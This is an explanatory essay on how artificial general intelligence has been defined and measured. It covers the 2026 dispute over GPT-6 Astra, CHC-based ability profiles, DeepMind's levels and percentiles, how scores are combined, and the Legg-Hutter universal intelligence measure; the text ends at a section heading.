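# Defining and measuring human-level general AI capability

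## What the terms mean and what a measurement needs

In its loosest common sense, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad cognitive capability at or above human level. People have used the term since the late 1990s without agreeing on how broad the capability must be, which humans to compare it with, or how to check whether a system has reached that level.

In September 2026 that vagueness led to differing statements about whether AGI had arrived, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the language models behind its ChatGPT assistant. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen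 Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The best-known evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quoted Greg Kamradt of the foundation, who credited the model with "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But in its own write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

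The two camps could have reached their positions without disagreeing about any score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize defined AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but did not think that its own games covered this definition. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim to AGI in the company's launch materials. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Judging a claim to AGI requires defining the term and then finding a measurement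 that fits the definition.

### Where the words came from

The goal predates the term. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction failed, as did a second wave of promises in the 1980s, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided the phrase "human-level AI" because it made them sound like dreamers.

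The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Some academic writers still reserve it for conscious machines, while others use it for any machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Many philosophers think a system could have all of a person's abilities without being conscious, so the term is a poor choice when the goal is to measure ability alone.

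*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "AGI" to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production and operations. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. (Legg is a co-author of the DeepMind paper, so this is his own account.) He suggested the phrase to Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book that he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007.

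Unlike Gubrud's definition, the one in that book does not mention humans, a difference that still matters. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. They did not say how versatile or how good at learning the system must be, whereas Gubrud's machine must be able to stand in for a person. Goertzel still holds this view, and told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

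The term AGI has since come to imply greater ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or intelligence well beyond human level, while others are really asking whether the machine is conscious. AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, but some newer ones require it to outdo nearly everyone.

### Level, breadth and likeness

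Much of the drift in meaning comes from confusing three properties that can vary separately. "Human-level" describes how well a system performs, "general" describes how wide a range of tasks it covers, and "human-like" describes the process it uses to get its results.

A pocket calculator shows how much level, breadth and human likeness can differ within one system. Its level is superhuman, because it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive. Its breadth is close to zero, since it cannot read the word problem that the numbers came from. It also doesn't work as a person does, with carried digits and half-remembered times tables. Musser compares the calculator with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A system can also be human-like without being broad or capable. Psychologists have written programs that reproduce the typical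 mistakes children make in subtraction, and such a program is more human-like than a calculator, but just as narrow and much worse at subtraction.

Level and breadth each need a reference point. Level needs a specified group of people, because "human" covers both untrained adults and leading specialists. Breadth needs a list of tasks, or at least a rule for choosing them. Ethan Mollick supplies both in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing essay about a newer Anthropic model. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. His verdict is that the model "almost" qualifies. The definition is debatable, but it is clear enough that evidence could overturn his verdict.

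The word "almost" also hints at the problem of uneven ability, of which the calculator is an extreme case. Current AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, with very high ability on some tasks and low ability on others that people find easy. A system's average score can be close to the human average even when it performs near that level on hardly any task.

Most definitions of AGI deliberately leave out process, meaning how a system produces its answers. Burnell and colleagues define abilities by what a system accomplishes and stay neutral on how, partly because they expect that some features of human cognition will turn out not to matter in machines and that machines will have processes humans lack. Alan Turing's test also leaves out inner workings, but it does require outward resemblance, since the machine must try to pass for a person in conversation. This neutrality is sensible for a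 definition but harder to maintain when interpreting a score, because how a system got its answers is evidence about what it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet. For example, a student who has memorised last year's exam answers and one who understands the subject may hand in the same paper, but only the second will cope with next year's exam.

### How a language model is made

That worry is acute for language models because of how developers build them. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

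In the first phase, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand, but a model that captures grammar gets a lower penalty than one that does not, and a model that also captures which city is the capital of Mongolia gets a lower one still. In Musser's report, Agüera y Arcas concludes that next-word prediction is a special sort of narrow task, because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the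 world.

A model fresh from pretraining will continue any kind of text, such as a recipe, a court transcript or a quarrel on a forum. It can therefore write in the voice of many characters, or personas. The second phase, post-training, turns this model into a product. Developers train it on examples of helpful replies and on people's judgments of which of two replies is better, which makes one persona, the assistant, the default. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or code that must pass its tests. This training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (fitting a model's behaviour to what people intend).

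Pretraining and post-training both complicate measurement. Pretraining exposes a model to a large share of everything people have published, including tests with their answer keys. Post-training adds reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that work whether or not a human has written anything like them, so the model is no longer trained only to predict what a human would write next.

### What any measurement requires

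Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly. An examiner has only a score on some tasks, and five conditions must hold before that score counts as a measurement.

An examiner who wants to know how well a model reasons might give it 200 logic puzzles. Reasoning, the property of interest, is called the construct. The score is distinct from the construct, and the remaining work is to establish how the two are related.

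Two hundred puzzles of one type measure skill at that type, and may not represent the other tasks that call for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower performance, in people as well as in machines, so they want each ability tested in several formats: multiple choice and open answers, text and images, single questions and long exchanges.

The examiner also needs a scoring rule that specifies more than the right answers. A language model may solve a puzzle on some attempts and fail on others because its output varies between runs. If it succeeds 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, counting only the first attempt gives an average score of 60%, while accepting the best of three gives about 94% (one minus 0.4 cubed). The scoring rule can also change what a test measures. ARC Prize counts the actions a player needs in each game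 as well as whether the player finishes, because completion alone does not show how efficiently the player learned to solve it.

To call a result "human-level", an examiner needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The wording of a baseline also matters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI test and together solved all of them. For the second test, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved. "Humans can solve 100%" is therefore true of both tests. This is useful evidence that the tasks are fair, but it doesn't give a typical person's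 score.

Finally, construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else. The examiner needs evidence of this, which might come from changing the names and numbers in the puzzles to see whether the score holds, or from checking whether a high score predicts success on other kinds of reasoning problems. The main rival explanation for a high score is pattern reproduction, in which the model matches stored examples or surface regularities and stops succeeding once these change. Evidence that a test is valid for people does not automatically carry over to machines, because examiners who set a test for people, such as a bar exam, can assume that no candidate has read most of the internet.

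Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, threatens a test's validity. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items the examiners keep private so that no model can have trained on them. ARC Prize, for example, reports leading scores only on task sets that it does not publish. Burnell and colleagues regret that many of the good existing tests are fully public. Keeping items private stops a model from recalling the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar items, and privacy does not fix a test that measures the wrong construct.

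Testers also have to decide whether to test a model alone or together with its harness, the software that normally gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on the software around it. The effect can be large, as with Astra, whose best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

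These requirements help explain the September disagreement. Huang's announcement met none of the five. ARC Prize had a construct, tasks, a scoring rule and a baseline from about 500 members of the public, but it did not claim to meet the last requirement. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation did not think success in them could represent the open-endedness of the real world.

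### Five positions and four questions

According to the AGI Society, no empirical test for AGI has general acceptance. Proposals over the years have included holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and doing a paid job, and these plainly measure different constructs. Behind the choice of test lie five positions on what human-level general intelligence would be:

- It is a profile of cognitive abilities, and a system has it when it matches people on every major ability, from perception to social understanding.
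- It is efficiency in learning, so that what counts is how little practice a system needs to pick up a skill it was not prepared for.
- It is the ability to do human work, and the evidence lies in jobs and projects, whatever the score on a psychological test.
- It already exists, because current language models handle an open-ended range of tasks, many of which nobody trained them to do.
- It is the wrong target, because the human level is an arbitrary mark that need not correspond to anything important in a machine.

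People who hold these views disagree on four questions. The first is whether training a chatbot to simulate people limits what it can do or shows how much it can do. The second is which tests can distinguish general capability from pattern reproduction, and whether examining the model's internals would help. The third is whether AI systems have one general capability to measure at all, or only separate skills that happen to improve together. The fourth is which humans a comparison with "humans" refers to, and what tools and how much time they have.

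## The view that human level is a profile of cognitive abilities

Humans are the one example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts, and psychologists have spent over a century identifying the abilities that make it up. People who see human level as a profile want to test machines on those same abilities. They argue that if a system matches people on every major ability, there is no good reason to call people generally intelligent but not the machine. If it doesn't match them, the profile shows which abilities fall short.

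Another attraction of this approach is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, without language models in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, rates the approach highly for breadth for this reason. A developer whose model fails at memory cannot drop memory from the definition. Yet AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting the literature on how to test it in people, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out.

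*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) is the most developed attempt to correct that. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. His co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the language-model critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped formulate the theory of human abilities that the paper uses.

### How psychologists found the abilities

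The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for it comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that uses a few unobserved variables to explain the correlations among many scores.

Suppose 1,000 people take forty short tests. People with large vocabularies will tend to do well on general knowledge, and people who are good at mentally rotating shapes will tend to be good at mentally folding paper. The correlation between vocabulary and rotation will be weaker. An analyst assumes that a person's score on each test is a weighted sum of their standing on a few factors, plus a remainder specific to the test, and looks for the weights that best reproduce the correlations between all the tests. With one factor and scores in standard units, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their weights,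 so tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If one factor leaves some correlations unexplained, the analyst adds another. The analyst names each factor after what its most heavily weighted tests have in common.

The factors correlate, and repeating the analysis on them produces a hierarchy. The CHC hierarchy has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as induction and spatial scanning. The broad abilities above them include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned from their culture). McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and the sense of bodily movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). A general factor is at the top of the hierarchy, but whether AI scores have anything like it is disputed.

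CHC theory is well established by the standards of psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues report that almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests moved towards it in the revisions of the late 1990s and 2000s. However, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also uses CHC to judge how general an AI system is, describes it as a model that researchers continually reorganise.

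### Ten domains and two models

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". A full score requires high proficiency in every ability on their list, which is more than a college degree guarantees, but it does not require the pooled expertise of all educated people.

The scheme drops six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list, because it is meant to assess the mind and not the quality of a machine's limbs or sensors. It rearranges the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models these scores:

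| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle drawn inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
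| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
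| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Human graders assign these scores by hand. The scheme describes tasks and gives examples, and a grader decides whether a model can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Passing an existing test usually counts as necessary but not sufficient, and graders should reword questions to catch a model that has trained on near copies. Grading by hand makes the scheme harder to game than a fixed set of questions and slower to go out of date. However, two graders can reach different totals for the same model, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

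The breakdown by ability is more informative than the totals. Ten of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from sight and hearing, which the assessed version of GPT-4 lacked. GPT-5 scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and working out what another person believes, half marks for induction and none for the card-sorting task. In memory retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. One sample question for avoiding invented facts asks what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, which never took place.

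GPT-5 is now several generations behind the leading models. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no later model seems to have a published score on the scheme. Since Hendrycks and colleagues treat ARC-type puzzles as tests of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would score higher than GPT-5's 7 in that domain. It is harder to guess whether it would still get 0 for memory storage.

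Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that closing the remaining gaps will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance that some system will score 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since said that newer models made him more confident in this forecast. A system with a zero in any domain cannot score above 90, so the forecast requires real progress on memory storage. A system could still reach 95 without parity, by earning half marks in memory storage and full marks everywhere else.

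### Turning ten scores into one

GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores. A point counts the same in every ability, so a high score in mathematics can offset a low one in memory. The geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because at least one of its scores is zero.

If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1 and its other scores stayed the same, the arithmetic mean would rise to 58%. The product of the ten scores would be 7,257,600, whose tenth root is about 4.85, so the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49%. If the extra point went to reasoning instead, the arithmetic mean would still rise to 58%, but the geometric mean would remain 0.

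The better rule depends on how the work uses the abilities. The arithmetic mean suits a collection of separate jobs that each draw on one ability, since failing at some leaves the others unaffected, while the geometric mean suits work that needs every ability at once. For example, an assistant running a two-month project has to remember what happened in the first week, and brilliant mathematics won't help if it can't. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the second view when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, yet they report an arithmetic mean. They admit that the total could mislead, since a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

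Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid committing to one rule by averaging over a family of them. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the generalised mean with exponent *p* is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which punishes gaps more severely still. Fourati calculates the result for exponents from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

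He argues from human psychology that strengths in some abilities should not offset gaps in others. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, weak working memory can limit reasoning, and a severe imbalance usually goes with some impairment. These findings are good evidence about people but weaker evidence about a machine, whose abilities may depend on one another in different ways.

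The number also depends on an arbitrary constant. Zero can't be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces zero scores with one millionth. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the exact value is 0. A constant a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. Fourati finds it reassuring that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the second ARC-AGI test, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages on the two tests have no common scale, and the match would have disappeared if ARC Prize had chosen easier puzzles.

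Any strict rule is also sensitive to how the domains are divided. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, although later versions of CHC separate them. If they counted as one domain, GPT-5 would get the average of its two scores, 2 out of 10. The arithmetic mean of its nine scores would then be 61%, and the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54% with no change in the model. Rounding matters nearly as much. The table gives GPT-5 a 0 for storage, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe the level elsewhere as "near 0%". Replacing the 0 with a tenth of a point would raise the geometric mean of the original ten scores to 39%.

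Equal weighting is also a choice. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which also takes its domains from CHC, assigns half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability because many researchers think the body is central to human thought. A system with no senses or limbs could score at most 50% on that scale. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues give 20 of 100 points to sight and hearing and leave out touch and bodily skill.

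The choice among these means does not change whether a system counts as AGI, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under all of them. It does affect claims about distance from AGI, such as the claim in the subtitle of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that AI is already halfway there. On the published scores, GPT-5 was 57%, 24% or 0% of the way to AGI, depending on the mean.

### Google DeepMind's levels and percentiles

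*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, preceded *A Definition of AGI* by two years. It rates systems on performance and breadth without combining them into a total score. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the six performance levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess engine can be rated superhuman in the narrow category and a chatbot emerging in the general one.

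Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as emerging AGI, meaning that they were equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their levels of AGI let people describe disagreements about it as matters of degree, but couldn't settle them because, as Scientific American notes, the paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the people used for comparison.

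In the 2026 framework, of which Morris is a co-author, Burnell and colleagues set out to supply what was missing. They criticise earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for failing to cover the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Their own list draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as on test scores. It has eight basic faculties:

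- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

The two lists differ enough to change how capable a system appears. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, general knowledge, literacy and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. In the DeepMind framework, knowledge of the world is one component of memory, and reading is one component of perception. Social cognition is a separate faculty in that framework, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off the DeepMind list because it depends partly on hardware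 and network connections, and they suggest measuring it separately.

In their protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty and plot the ten percentiles as a profile. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues stop at the 99th percentile because the highest score in a sample is hard to estimate with confidence.

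A system that beats the median on all ten faculties falls between those cases. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of those people would pass the same test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, which makes all-rounders more common. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the proportion would be one in eleven. To be human-level in this sense, a machine must have more even abilities than most people do. This is a higher bar than "as good as a typical person", though it may be reasonable for a system that will stand in for many different people.

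Percentiles do not remove the aggregation problem either, because each faculty covers many tasks and testers still have to combine the results into one score before they can rank it against people. The simplest method would be to pool the task scores, but Burnell and colleagues think a statistical model of the system's ability could do better. The choice of method can change the result greatly. When Fourati averaged the task scores differently within the reasoning domain of *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5's score fell from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, because it scored zero on a card-sorting task worth a single point.

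The DeepMind paper profiles three hypothetical systems. Profiling real systems requires tests that did not exist when Burnell and colleagues wrote the paper. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academic researchers to build private tests.

### What a human test measures in a machine

Both schemes borrow tests or concepts that psychologists developed for people. The main objection is that a test valid for people can measure something else in a machine that reaches its answers differently.

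In one working-memory task, a psychologist reads out a list of nonsense words and a person has to put them in alphabetical order, which requires holding the words in mind while rearranging them. The task would be trivial for someone who had the words on paper. A language model is more like the person with the paper, because the words stay in its input while it composes an answer. Its success shows that it can use the information in its input, which is a useful ability but may not be the one that limits people.

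Factor analysis is also limited because it works only on differences between people. If all healthy adults have an ability to about the same degree, their scores don't differ and no factor appears, even if many other abilities depend on it. CHC could therefore fully describe how people vary and still omit abilities that nobody thought to test because nobody lacked them. Machines may fall short in exactly these abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding tasks that psychologists would see no point in giving to adults, such as remembering who one talked to yesterday. The century of evidence behind CHC does not cover these additions, which rest on the researchers' own judgment about AI systems.

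*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sets out the evidence needed for different uses of a benchmark score. A score that describes how a model did on a given set of tasks needs little more than correct marking. A score used to predict performance elsewhere has to be checked against that performance on new cases. Comparing different families of models takes separate evidence that the test items mean the same thing for each family. The paper also describes a case in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests made for people, and the ranking did not match how the models behaved on corresponding practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This doesn't show that tests of mathematics or memory fail in the same way, because sexism and racism are attitudes, and a model's stated attitudes can easily differ from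 its behavior.

Test scores can also depend heavily on how answers are marked. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, marked the same answers to CHC-style questions both by requiring an exact match with the expected answer and by asking another language model whether the answer was right. On the quantitative questions, GPT-5 got 28% by the first method and 97% by the second, presumably because it explained its answers where the key had only a number. Reddy concludes that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. The paper is a poor basis for this claim because its figures contradict each other. It reports perfect exact-match scores on knowledge questions, but also gives an example in which a full-sentence answer naming Paris as the capital of France gets zero. A difference between marking methods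 is a reason to choose the method carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether the tests suit machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues address the general worry by testing narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They call this kind of compensation "capability contortions". Their main example is the use of very long inputs in place of long-term memory. Users paste in whole codebases or months of notes, and the model appears to remember them, but it has stored nothing and must reread everything each time. They expect this to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, because it takes a lot of computation and overloads the model's attention. Search tools can similarly hide how unreliably a model recalls facts.

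Burnell and colleagues give nearly the opposite reply. They score what a system accomplishes, not how, so a successful workaround counts as an ability. They define memory as how well a system keeps track of information over time, and deliberately ignore the human division into short-term and long-term stores, which may not apply to machines. A chatbot that kept a file of notes on every conversation and consulted it reliably could therefore do well on memory. It is less clear how the chatbot would score under Hendrycks and colleagues' criteria. Their sample tasks only require the system to recall yesterday's topic, which it could do, but their discussion of contortions suggests that they would not regard the file as true storage.

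Experiments could partly settle the disagreement. If the notes are a contortion that hides a missing ability, the chatbot should do worse as the history grows longer, or when it has to combine many small lessons that no single note contains. If it keeps up with people over months of work, it is hard to see what ability it would be missing. DeepMind's neutrality about process is defensible on these terms, but it makes the range of tasks more important. A tester who ignores how a system works can judge it only by its performance, and so needs tasks varied enough to expose a method that works in some conditions and fails in others.

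Neither group has yet shown that its profile predicts what a system will do outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is not a direct predictor of automation. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they acknowledge that these links still have to be demonstrated. Psychologists spent decades gathering that kind of evidence for human intelligence tests by comparing scores with results at school and at work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine can't necessarily do what a person with the same score on a human exam could do.

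A list of abilities can also capture only a limited kind of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that breadth in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues means covering many domains, and does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. In principle, a developer could train a model on each domain in turn until it passed, and rewording the questions would not expose this. Few of the hundred points depend on learning during the test: ten for memory storage, one for the card-sorting task, and arguably four for induction.

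## The view that generality is efficiency at learning new skills

People who equate generality with efficiency at learning new skills distrust any test whose tasks developers can foresee, because developers could train a model separately for each domain of a profile. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. His extreme example is a table that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by copying the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could play any given video game well, but those entries would be useless in a different game.

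OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. But within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of general ability in people than in machines. A chess grandmaster had to learn the game, and someone who can learn chess that well can probably learn much else. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its programmers had done most of the learning. On this view, generality should be judged by how quickly a system becomes good at a task that neither it nor its developers anticipated.

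### A definition without humans

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already tried to define intelligence on a scale that would apply to any machine or animal. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned each part of it into mathematics. An agent takes actions, and its environment responds with observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is

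Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
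- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

E is infinite, so its environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, part of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

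Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns 2^(−k) on turn k if it presses a different button from last time. In the second, it stands at the foot of a playground slide, where resting on turn k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down on the following turn and earns 2^(−k) for that turn. The third environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. (The buttons and the slide are Legg and Hutter's examples, slightly simplified. The program lengths below are invented.)

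A specialist plays perfect chess, but elsewhere it always presses the same button and rests at the foot of the slide. A generalist alternates the buttons and climbs whenever it can, but loses at chess. For simplicity, both follow these strategies from the first turn.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
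| Slide | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.00098 | 0.036 |

The generalist scores about 37 times as much as the specialist. Even the specialist gets nearly all its points from resting at the slide, because chess takes so long to describe that winning at it adds only a millionth.

Nobody can calculate such a score exactly for the full set of environments. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. A long search can find shorter descriptions, and so put an upper limit on K, but it may never establish that it has found the shortest one.

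Program length also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Any general-purpose computer can imitate another by using a translator program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of the translator. This limit still allows large changes in weight, because each extra bit halves the weight. On a machine with chess built in, two bits might be enough to describe the game. Its weight would rise from a millionth to a quarter, and the specialist would easily beat the generalist. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they know of no elegant solution.

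*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the weighting in principle. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematical definition.

Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating random environments and testing an agent in each. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed another practical version in 2010, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. It adjusts the complexity of the environments to how well the agent is doing. An examiner can stop it at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

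### Chollet's definition

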